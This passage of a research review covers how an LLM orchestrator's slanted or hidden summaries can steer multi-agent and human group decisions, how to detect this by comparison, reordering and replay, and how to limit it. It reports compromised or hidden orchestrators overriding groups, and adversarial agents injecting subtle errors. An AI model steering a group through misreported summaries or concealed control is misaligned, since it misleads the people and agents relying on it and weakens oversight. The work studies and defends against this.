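That panellist had little chance of learning why the others disagreed. Most of them had multiplied the payment by the payment rate in their private reasoning, but none mentioned this in their written answers, so the mediator had no explanation to pass on.

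In the GPT-5.1 panel, at least one written answer did include the calculation. The one panellist with a higher estimate kept it and suggested that the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Access to the others' reasons may have helped it keep its estimate, but the two panels also ran on different models, and one case from each isn't enough to tell whether the reasons or the model explains the difference.

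When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to remove the ambiguity, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000. The researchers also varied the evidence, the personas and the models, but not the slant of the summary. The whole ransomware study took 100 calls to GPT-5.1 and cost about $11, so a researcher could afford to test the effect of slant by replaying the discussion many times with different summaries.

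An organiser can also influence a panel by choosing what it discusses next. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025), an organising agent turned each round's answers into new questions, over five rounds. The agent worked from the average answers and did not pick out the questions on which panellists disagreed most. The researchers ran the same configuration three times, so they did not test how choosing different questions would have changed the result.

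Bertolotti and Mari considered the bandwagon effect, a form of conformity, negligible in their system because the simulated experts don't differ in strength of personality. The Opus panellist gave way to an average rather than to a forceful colleague, which is evidence against this reasoning.

### Summaries compared with full transcripts

Wu and colleagues found that summaries cut the tokens used in a debate by about 70%. They also measured the accuracy of each group's final majority vote. In one condition, the agents read the full text of earlier rounds. This is the standard approach, for which the researchers cite Yilun Du and colleagues' 2023 work on debate. In another, the agents read a model-written summary that highlighted agreements and disagreements. In a third, they received the complete transcript as a compact image. The table averages the results for four models with 7 to 12 billion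 parameters.

| Questions | Correct with full text | Correct with summary | Correct with image of transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.7% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 45.4% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 31.0% | 32.2% | 32.6% |

Summaries did better than full text in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. But the researchers had to cut overlong transcripts, so some of the advantage may come from the text they removed.

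The image results also suggest that the gain didn't depend on a summariser selecting material. Images of the complete transcript did better than summaries in 11 of the 12 combinations, although the researchers had to train an extra component so that the models could read them. Summaries reduced the token counts, but debates with summaries took about 6% longer than those with full text because a model had to write a new summary after every round.

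In the summary condition, each agent's prompt contained only the summary, the problem and instructions to analyse earlier solutions critically. An agent could therefore see its own previous solution only if the summariser had included it. Ni and Zou's results on hidden first answers suggest that this design may be especially vulnerable to a slanted summary. Wu and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the format of the record but not its slant.

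### People with a model as facilitator

In three other experiments, people held the discussion in a text chat with a model as facilitator. The participants could check what the facilitator wrote against the conversation, which agents that read only a summary cannot do.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide a real donation budget among charities. Their first study, with 204 participants, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675 participants, used Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared a facilitator built around summaries, one that looked for common problems such as premature agreement, and no facilitator.

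The other two experiments used hidden-profile tasks, in which each member knows different facts and the group has to combine them to find the best option. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator told to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate. A GPT-5 facilitator wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately.

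The table compares each kind of model facilitation with no facilitation.

| Experiment and facilitator | Information shared | Consensus | Choice made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues, summaries | Everyone had the same information | Rose 8.5 points during discussion, against 7.1 without; not significant | One charity's share was 3.8 percentage points lower |
| Parisi and colleagues, common problems | Everyone had the same information | Rose 7.1 points, the same as without | The same charity's share was 5.5 percentage points lower |
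| Alsobay and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2.9 more facts per group | Not a measured outcome | 23% chose the best city, against 31% without; not significant |
| Córdova and colleagues, messages to the group | 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 | Unanimous votes more likely | 56.5% chose the best candidate unanimously, against 32.6% |
| Córdova and colleagues, private messages | 1.9 private facts, against 1.7; not significant | Unanimous votes more likely | 56.5%, against 32.6% |

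### Shifts in the charity allocations

Facilitators could do little to improve consensus in the charity task, because the median group without one reached 100 on Parisi and colleagues' 100-point scale after five minutes of discussion. The researchers had also told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence over the real donations.

The change in what groups chose, which affected the Global Fund for Women, is more relevant to steering. Each group divided its budget among three charities, so a loss of 3.8 percentage points was about a ninth of the average one-third share. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible comparisons, so one or two false positives would be unsurprising at the usual 5% threshold. But both shifts for this charity had p-values below 0.001, which makes chance a less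 likely explanation.

Parisi and colleagues call these shifts "algorithmic steering". However, they compared these groups with groups that had no facilitator, and a faithful summary might have had the same effect. The facilitator built around common problems also caused a larger shift than the one built around summaries, so summarising can't fully explain the shifts.

After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. In one discussion from the first study, a group had to divide money between two animal charities and a charity for orphans. One member proposed giving 40% to each animal charity and 20% to the orphans. The second preferred 50% for each animal charity but was willing to change. The third favoured the animal charities but gave no figures.

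The facilitator restated both splits but left out the second member's willingness to change. The first member then offered to accept 50% for each animal charity, and the facilitator proposed giving the orphans nothing, but asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share. It had reported the numbers correctly, but a tentative preference had become the proposal under discussion. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happened. The model in this study also had only a minimal prompt, whereas the later summarising facilitator was told not to suggest allocations.

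Participants in the second study clearly preferred discussions with a facilitator. Many of those who chose the summarising facilitator praised its structure or said that it included everyone. But messages were no more evenly spread among members than without it, and members rated feeling heard at 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 without a facilitator. The summariser wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the 128 the three people wrote in total. A summariser's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it represents people fairly or improves their decisions.

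The researchers varied the model in the first study and the facilitation strategy in the second. They never held both constant while changing only the slant of a summary.

### When sharing more facts improves the decision

Alsobay and colleagues found that getting more facts into a discussion may not change its outcome. They scored each city by subtracting the number of unfavourable facts from the number of favourable ones. Across all 30 facts, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but the researchers distributed the facts so that the runner-up looked best to each member.

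The GPT-4o facilitator got more people to contribute. In 61% of its groups, every member added at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. This may have come more from direct requests than from its running list of pros and cons, since 68% of its messages addressed a particular member by name. Human facilitators did so in 25% of their messages, and they did not significantly increase the number of facts shared.

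Only 23% of groups with the GPT-4o facilitator chose the best city, but 63% would have if they had simply scored the facts they mentioned. Some of these departures from the scoring may not have been mistakes, since groups could reasonably give some facts more weight than others. Still, the final choice was more closely tied to information about the runner-up than to information about the best city, which suggests that members' first impressions continued to influence them.

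Participants nevertheless rated the facilitators positively for drawing out information, summarising it and keeping the group on task. The researchers varied whether a group had a facilitator and whether the facilitator was a person or a model, but not the slant of what the facilitator wrote.

Córdova and colleagues' facilitator had more success. Each time someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or arguing against an emerging consensus. It sent the highest-scoring response only if the score was above 70. It had access only to the chat, not to the candidates' ratings or the identity of the best candidate.

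Several differences between the two experiments could explain why only this facilitator improved decisions. In the hiring task, members' information pointed to different candidates, so the group didn't start with a shared preference for the wrong one. Participants also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The groups were smaller, the model was newer, and the facilitator could challenge an early consensus.

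The experiments also defined success differently. Alsobay and colleagues counted the decision most members reported, while Córdova and colleagues required all three members to vote for the best candidate. Because facilitation made unanimous votes more likely, part of the improvement may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already favoured the best candidate.

Nearly all participants with a facilitator received at least one summary, and most also received a counter-argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the other messages. It compared group messages with private ones, but it didn't compare accurate summaries with slanted ones.

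The correct decision was reached by 26 of 46 groups when the facilitator messaged the whole group, and by 26 of 46 when it messaged members privately. Participants rated the group facilitator higher on all eight usability questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Some people in the private condition disliked that members received different messages.

### Hiding the orchestrator

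Participants in these experiments knew when a model was facilitating. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) hid the orchestrator from some teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Its summaries arrived with the notice "Team policy has been updated". Other teams had a visible leader that sent summaries under its own name at three fixed points in the discussion, and a third set had no coordinator. The study included 365 runs.

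In the first task, an automated building system made increasingly coercive demands of the agents, who played its residents. Fukui combined the share of private messages with counts of protective and sexual words to measure what the paper calls "dissociation". Under a long set of ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored nearly one standard deviation higher than those with a visible leader. Workers under a hidden orchestrator sent 11% of their messages privately, compared with 5% under a visible leader and 6% with no coordinator.

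These figures describe patterns of wording and message type and aren't evidence of a mental state like dissociation in people. Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked the keyword measures against human judgments. The hidden orchestrator wrote far more in private than its workers did, but its prompt said that members couldn't directly see its statements, which gave it an obvious reason to.

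In the second task, teams reviewed a software specification. All 125 teams given a version with three planted faults were scored as finding at least one, and Fukui interprets this as evidence that hidden orchestration did not harm the work. But the scoring relied on keywords, and all 60 teams given a clean version also used at least one keyword. The score therefore can't reliably distinguish finding a fault from discussing the same subject. Even if every detection was genuine, the task was too easy to reveal a difference between the teams.

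Fukui's visible leader also had instructions to "make final decisions". An orchestrator that controls the final answer can override the group entirely, as the compromised one in MADBench did every time. Such overrides don't measure how much summaries steer the agents, because the agents' own answers need not change.

The study also can't isolate the effect of hiding the orchestrator, because the label on the summary changed at the same time. An agent may treat a leader's summary as one participant's account and a policy update as an instruction. If so, the label could raise λ even when the text is accurate. Separating the two effects would require sending the same text under each label while keeping the orchestrator hidden. Fukui did not make that comparison or vary the slant of the summaries.

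## Detecting and limiting biased summaries

An operator who has stored the agents' answers can test an orchestrator's summary by comparing it with those answers, requesting it again with the answers in a different order, or replaying the round with a different summary. Only a replay measures displacement (d), the change in the group's outcome that the summary's slant causes. The other two tests take less work and can show what is wrong with the text. All three require the system to save each answer before the orchestrator reads it, somewhere the orchestrator can't edit it.

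### Comparing the summary with the answers

The first test has four steps.

1. A program reads each agent's choice from a fixed field in its answer and counts the votes or computes the average.
2. The investigator lists the distinct reasons on each side and records how many of them appear in the summary. This share is the side's coverage.
3. Subtracting the true support from the reported support gives the summary bias (b).
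4. A separate model reads the summary alone and names the option it favours, if any.

Methods such as RIVER, which splits text into single claims, can automate much of the second step. In the fourth step, the model must be allowed to answer "neither". The instructions for the stance judge in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) include this option for texts that express no stance or whose overall stance is unclear.

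A summary of the software company's discussion might report the three-to-two vote for release but omit the erased settings. It would pass the third step, with b equal to zero, but fail the second, because its coverage of the case for delay would be zero.

General measures of text similarity are poor at detecting when a summary leaves out a participant. When Cunningham and colleagues scored simple summaries of a toy debate with two common measures, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, paraphrasing lowered the scores more than leaving out a speaker or crediting a statement to the wrong one. They therefore extract the part of a summary about each speaker, compare it with that speaker's own speech, and average the results. Because an average can still hide a missing participant, the lowest score is worth reporting too. For example, a summary that scores 0.9 for each of eleven agents and zero for the twelfth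 has an average of 0.83.

Coverage and faithfulness also need separate scores. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), increasing the number of models that debated a summary from three to nine improved its coverage but not its faithfulness. Repeated rounds of self-correction had the same result.

This test can miss slanted wording. "Three agents found that the tests passed; two worry about erased settings" gives the right count and both reasons, but it presents one side's case as a fact and the other's as a feeling. A model that checks which side the text favours may notice the difference, unless it shares the summariser's bias. Estornell and Liu (2024) proved in *Multi-LLM Debate* that, within a mathematical model of debate, accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception, and they noted that models with similar training data are likely to share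 misconceptions. Their result concerns debaters, but a checker built on the same model as the orchestrator has the same weakness. A program should therefore do the counting, and a person or a model from another developer should check the wording.

The test also can't find reasons that the agents left out of their answers. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels, the mediator had no explanation to pass on because nobody had written one down.

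### Rearranging the answers

The second test looks for influences on the summary other than what the agents wrote. The investigator first requests several summaries of the same answers in the same order, to see how much the text varies by chance, and then changes the order. With five answers, moving whichever answer is last to the front four times gives five orders, including the original, and each answer appears in each position once.

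An investigator who rearranges one discussion only a few times can detect only large effects. If an orchestrator omits 30% of the answers in the middle of a discussion and 10% of those elsewhere, the investigator needs about 60 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The investigator can test the effect of labels in the same way, by swapping the agents' names or roles, so that the security engineer's answer appears under the marketing manager's title, and requesting a new summary. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) found widespread bias among debating agents based on whose answer they were reading. The agents deferred to their peers far more often than they favoured themselves. A summariser may be less sensitive to identity than a debater, so it is worth testing separately.

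Changing the order or the names won't reveal an orchestrator that always favours release, because the slant stays the same. To detect that slant, the investigator can write two sets of answers with the same reasons but opposite majorities, three to two for release in one and three to two for delay in the other. An even-handed orchestrator should describe the majority in similar terms in both. A clear difference between the summaries doesn't show that the agents would have decided differently after reading them.

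### Replaying the round

The third test measures the effect on the group directly.

1. Restore the saved state of the discussion as it was after the agents' first answers.
2. Write a faithful summary in the same format as the one the orchestrator sent, and of about the same total length.
3. Have the agents answer again in four separate runs: after the summary sent, after the faithful summary, after all the raw answers, and after no information about the others. Keep everything else in the prompt the same, including whether agents can see their own first answers.
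4. Record each agent's own final answer, then apply the system's decision rule.
5. Do the same for many other discussions and average the differences.

Suppose the agents' first estimates of the chance that the release fails average 40%, and the four runs give these results.

| What the agents read before answering again | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the others | 42% |
| All the raw answers | 46% |
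| The faithful summary | 45% |
| The summary sent | 36% |

Here d is 36 − 45, or −9 percentage points. Comparing with the first estimates would have given a shift of only −4 points, and comparing with the run without information would have given −6. That run is still useful because it shows how much the agents change their estimates on their own. The one-point gap between the raw answers and the faithful summary is the effect of condensing the answers. If the gap were much larger, the investigator would need to check whether the supposedly faithful summary is itself slanted.

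In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), researchers replace the responses of chosen agents in a chosen round with fixed biased text, then track whether later decisions move toward or away from it. Every model receives the same bias because the researchers change the message instead of instructing an agent to be biased. An investigator could run the same test on an orchestrator's summary.

The agents need to produce their first answers only once. *OrchSLM* (2026) illustrates this with routers, which are programs that choose among several models' answers. Different routers can pick different answers from the same stored set.

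A replay also has to separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the orchestrator's own opinion. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), agents playing a judge, a doctor and an engineer consider which of three people should have priority. A summariser then condenses their analyses and adds its own assessment, and agents playing a lawyer and a merchant read only the summariser's text. If the lawyer and merchant agree with the summariser, they may be following the reported views or the summariser's assessment. Replaying the round without the assessment would show which one influenced them.

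If the replay starts in a later round, the saved answers already reflect the earlier summaries. To measure the total displacement, the investigator has to start from the first answers and use faithful summaries throughout.

If slanted summaries raise the estimate by 9 points in half the discussions and lower it by 9 in the other half, the average d is zero even though every discussion was steered. To detect this, the investigator can check whether outcomes differ more between the two summaries than between repeated runs of the same one. A replay also can't detect a slant that the faithful summary shares, or an omission that didn't affect this group but might affect another.

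### How many cases a replay needs

For each discussion, subtract the outcome after the faithful summary from the outcome after the summary sent. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of s and the investigator wants to detect an average shift of δ, the number of discussions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ².

The first number sets the significance level at 5%, and the second sets the power, the chance of detecting a shift of that size, at 80%. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a shift of 3, n is 7.84 × 100 / 9, or 87.1, which rounds up to 88. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many discussions, about 350.

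Detecting bias usually takes more cases when the group makes a yes-or-no decision than when it makes a numerical estimate. Suppose a slanted summary changes the decision from delay to release in 10% of discussions and from release to delay in 4%. The share of releases rises by 6 percentage points, and the investigator needs about 300 discussions to detect that increase.

Replaying one discussion 88 times would measure d well for that discussion but provide no evidence about others. Repeated runs reduce the random variation within each discussion. If 64 of the 100 units of variance come from randomness between runs, averaging four runs of each summary cuts the variance to 52, so 46 discussions are enough. But that takes 184 pairs of runs instead of 88, so adding discussions requires fewer runs if the operator has them.

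The four runs cost little if the answers are short. With five agents, they require 20 revised answers per discussion, or 1,760 for 88 discussions. That would cost about $190 at roughly the price per call in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study.

An operator who can't replay every discussion can use the record of the agents' positions to choose which to replay. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that don't require a known right answer. In one, an agent gains influence whenever another agent moves toward the first agent's previous position, and gains more if the agent that moved explained itself well. The score for how concentrated influence is runs from 0, if all agents have equal influence, to 1, if one agent has all of it. A group of five in which one agent has 60% of the influence and the others have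 10% each scores 0.24. Another measure flags groups that converge almost entirely in one round.

Pitre and colleagues found that their measures matched people's judgments of debates better than consensus or a model's overall rating did. When an orchestrator is involved, however, only a replay can show whether an agent's high influence score came from a good argument or from the orchestrator presenting its position favourably.

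### Reducing the bias in the summary

The simplest way to reduce b is to have a program, rather than the orchestrator, write the figures. The program can count the votes, or compute whichever average the system uses for its final result, and insert the figure after the orchestrator has written the rest. This makes b zero for reported support and uses almost no extra tokens, but the orchestrator can still choose which reasons to include.

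Requiring direct quotations limits the orchestrator's choice of what to include. Each agent can mark one sentence of its answer for the summary, and a program can check that the sentence appears there word for word. At 40 tokens per sentence, twelve agents would add about 480 tokens. This preserves a warning from a lone agent that noticed a problem, such as erased settings, but it also gives a foolish objection as much space as a serious one.

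Each agent can also compare a draft summary with its own answer and list anything missing or distorted. Reading the draft might change the agent's answer, because it reveals the others' views. The operator can avoid this by giving the task to a temporary copy of the agent and then deleting the copy. The check requires one more call per agent in every round. It won't expose a false vote count, since each agent can see only its own vote.

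Several independent summarisers help if they make different errors. Suppose each one's b varies around zero with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The average of k summarisers' reports then has a standard deviation of

s × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the errors of three summarisers each have standard deviation s, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.58s when the errors are uncorrelated, but 0.93s when the correlation between each pair, ρ, is 0.8. Averaging doesn't reduce a slant that all three share. Three copies of one model therefore cost three times as much as one but are likely to offer little protection against biased summaries.

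### Reducing reliance on the summary

Other measures lower the reliance weight (λ). The operator can save every agent's first answer before any agent reads about the others, then show each agent its own answer in every later prompt. In Ni and Zou's experiments, a visible first answer made three models less likely to give in to a false majority but a fourth more likely, so the operator should test this measure on the model in use.

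In a stronger version, each agent solves the problem again from the original documents, without earlier summaries in its prompt, before it reads the new summary. An agent that gives weight to this fresh answer behaves more like an anchored agent, so a series of slanted summaries moves it less. The extra answer roughly doubles the amount each agent writes.

Agents can also read the raw answers beside the summary to check its count and find omitted reasons. If five agents write 300 tokens each and the summary has 200, the group's total reading for the round rises from 1,000 tokens to 8,500. This total grows with the square of the number of agents, and a long discussion may exceed the context window. Letting agents open individual answers on request would use fewer tokens, but an agent that trusts the summary has little reason to open them.

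Estornell and Liu suggest shortening the reading another way, by passing on only the answers that differ most from one another. They proved that, in their model, this makes a group less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half the agents share. But the selected answers don't show how many agents hold each view, so they need to come with an accurate count.

Removing names from the answers may help too. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, anonymity generally reduced switches from right answers to wrong ones more than switches from wrong to right. Distortions caused by identity also accumulated over longer debates. An orchestrator can undo this protection by describing one anonymous agent as the expert.

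### Trials against conformity and misleading agents

Researchers have tested several systems that make agents less likely to follow a wrong majority or a deceptive agent. None of the trials described here gave agents a deliberately slanted summary, so the results are only indirect evidence about steering through summaries.

*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines a prompt with a scoring rule. The prompt describes a setting with adversarial agents and includes an instruction for each agent to change its answer only if there is a clear sign that the answer is wrong. A program then scores the answers from every round instead of counting only the last ones. An agent's first answer earns 20 points, and an answer earns 20 more each time the agent keeps it. When an agent switches, its new answer gains 30 points and its old one loses 25. In the kth round of revision, the program divides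 these points by k + 1.

The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of questions after one round of revision.

| Prompt | Majority vote on the last answers | Score across all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Scoring added 7 to 9 percentage points, while the prompt added only 2 to 3. One round with the new system was about as accurate as two rounds of ordinary debate, or more accurate, which saves tokens. But on questions of logic and knowledge, agents did better with the standard prompt. Cui and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge switch answers more or less at random when told to resist the majority.

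The scoring rule would protect a group from some slanted summaries. Suppose four agents first choose delay and one chooses release, and a false summary persuades two of the four to switch. Release wins the final vote by three to two, but delay wins on points, 75 to 60. But if the first vote is three to two for delay, a single switch gives release both the majority and the higher score. The rule counts a switch as evidence that the new answer is better, which is a mistake if the orchestrator caused the switch by misreporting the discussion.

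In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) test a system called DEAR with Qwen3-8B agents. DEAR measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One trained program uses these measurements to choose which peers' answers each agent reads, and another adjusts how random the agent's output is.

| Method | Mathematics | Thousand tokens per problem | Other questions | Thousand tokens per question |
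|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4.5 | 68.2% | 3.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33.5 | 65.5% | 24.3 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10.9 | 73.7% | 7.6 |

DEAR also outperformed ordinary debate with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on harder mathematics rose from 49.3% to 62.6%. DEAR's programs learn from problems with known answers, but a company deciding whether to release an update has few of those. The programs also control whose views an agent sees, so an operator who wanted a particular result could train them to leave out opposing views.

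*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a stance-neutral summary of each round for a different purpose, to search a record of past debates for similar situations. The agents still read one another's responses. The system marks each response as high or low confidence according to how often the agent that wrote it was right in those situations, or leaves it unmarked if the record is inconclusive.

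On economics questions that most agents initially got wrong, groups using Qwen2.5-7B recovered the right answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% in ordinary debates. The confidence marks reduced the rate at which agents abandoned right answers from 41% to 26% on the engineering questions, but the rate rose slightly on economics. The summaries added about 1,900 to 2,800 tokens per question, and the whole method took 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary debate. Jin and colleagues didn't compare neutral summaries with slanted ones, so these gains aren't evidence that neutral wording helped.

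*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) examines deliberate manipulation. In the main experiments, three of five agents injected subtle errors. Each agent had a credibility score that rose or fell after every question, based on the quality of the team's answer and the agent's contribution to it. A coordinator model received these scores when it combined the agents' answers.

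Ebrahimi and colleagues report that credibility scores raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points, though it fell by 7 points in one setting. But they assume that the coordinator is trustworthy, and a biased summariser breaks that assumption. If a slanted summary led honest agents to a wrong answer, the system might lower those agents' scores.

### Fewer rounds, or a vote before any discussion

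Reducing the number of rounds (T) limits displacement because each slanted summary can add to the effect of the last. Extra rounds often bring little benefit. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, with these average results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
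| Agents read all answers, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Agents read all answers, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent combines answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent combines answers, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The central agent wrote an updated response from the others' answers, so its low scores don't directly measure what happens when agents read a summary and decide for themselves. With Qwen, most of the gap between the central agent and the vote came from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five sets, the central agent averaged 68.5% after two rounds and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the gap on those five sets was much larger, with the central agent at 57.9% and the vote at 66.1%.

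Choi and colleagues explain the weak results of debate with a mathematical model. Each agent holds points for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. After reading N answers, the agent adds one point to an option for every answer that chose it. Suppose it starts with S points and a probability p of answering correctly, and the agents it reads have the same average probability. On average, Np of their answers will be right, so the expected new probability is

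(S × p + N × p) / (S + N) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Some debates improve the agents' answers and others make them worse, but on average the agents' accuracy doesn't change. In the experiments, average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. Voting is more accurate than a single agent because independent errors partly cancel out, provided the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one.

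The martingale result no longer holds if the orchestrator misreports the answers. If it understates the share of right answers by b, the expected probability after one summary is

p − b × N / (S + N),

so N/(S + N) has the role of λ. For agents that start with five points and read five answers per round, a b of 10 percentage points lowers accuracy by 5 points in the first round, 3.3 in the second and 2.5 in the third. The effect shrinks because the agents accumulate points and give each new report less weight.

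The model's agents count answers without evaluating the reasons for them, so the model leaves out the main purpose of a discussion. An agent with a decisive fact has no more influence than one that guessed. In the experiments, debate sometimes did better than voting. For example, when agents answered medical questions in roles such as doctor and psychologist, those that read all answers scored 84.2% after two rounds, compared with 82.4% for the vote.

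Choi and colleagues also tried two rules that favour the majority. Under one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous majority. Under the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's two-round average from about 73% to 76%, close to the result of majority voting. These rules would give more influence to a false majority reported by a dishonest orchestrator, so a program should determine which answer has the majority.

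A vote on the independent first answers has a d of zero because no agent has read a summary, but it also prevents agents from learning from good arguments. In the software example, the three agents that don't know about the erased settings would outvote the two that do. A compromise is to record the first vote, then hold the discussion, and replay the round or ask a person to review it whenever the discussion changes the result.

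### Treating the agents' messages as evidence

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that an orchestrator should keep a probability for each hypothesis and update it by Bayes' rule as messages arrive. After message z from agent i, the orchestrator calculates

new weight of h = old weight of h × (probability of z if h is true)^α,

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The exponent α is the agent's reliability. A value of 1 counts the message in full, and a smaller value counts it less. The orchestrator consults another agent only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, which may also shorten the discussion.

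Suppose three agents favour release because of the same test report, and two favour delay because of separate, equally strong findings. If each of the three agents' messages has a weight α of 1/3, together they count as one finding, so the evidence favours delay.

Since the orchestrator combines the evidence, the agents don't need to read a summary that could steer them, but the orchestrator gains the power to decide. If a language model estimates how strongly each message supports each side, its estimates could also be biased. If the system logs those estimates, investigators could at least repeat the calculation with different ones.

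Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be wrong and that repeated messages may not be independent. They recommend calibrating the estimates on past tasks with known outcomes and referring fragile decisions to a person. Their paper presents a design with examples and doesn't report a trial.

### Two measures applied to one case

Suppose anchored agents read summaries that overstate the group's estimate by 10 percentage points each time, and their λ is 0.6. In the long run,

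d = λb / (1 − λ) = 0.6 × 10 / 0.4 = 15 points.

Now suppose a program reports the average, but the orchestrator's selection of reasons still makes the group's view seem 4 points higher than it is. Suppose also that showing the raw answers beside the summary would lower λ to 0.4. These reductions are illustrative, since the trials didn't measure them.

| Measures | b | λ | d after one summary | Long-run d |
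|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 15 |
| Average computed by a program | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Raw answers beside the summary | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Both | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Stopping after a single summary would reduce d from 15 to 6 without either measure, as much as the program achieves over many rounds.

Lowering λ reduces the long-run displacement most when agents rely heavily on the summary. Reducing λ from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the displacement from 9b to 4b, while reducing λ from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts it only from 0.43b to 0.25b.

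Agents with a lower λ also respond less to honest summaries. If their first estimates span 40 points, one faithful summary narrows the range to 16 points at a λ of 0.6 but only to 24 at 0.4. They therefore take longer to agree and learn less from another agent that has found a real fault. Reducing b doesn't have this drawback, so an operator should usually try that first, by using computed figures and quoted reasons in the summaries.
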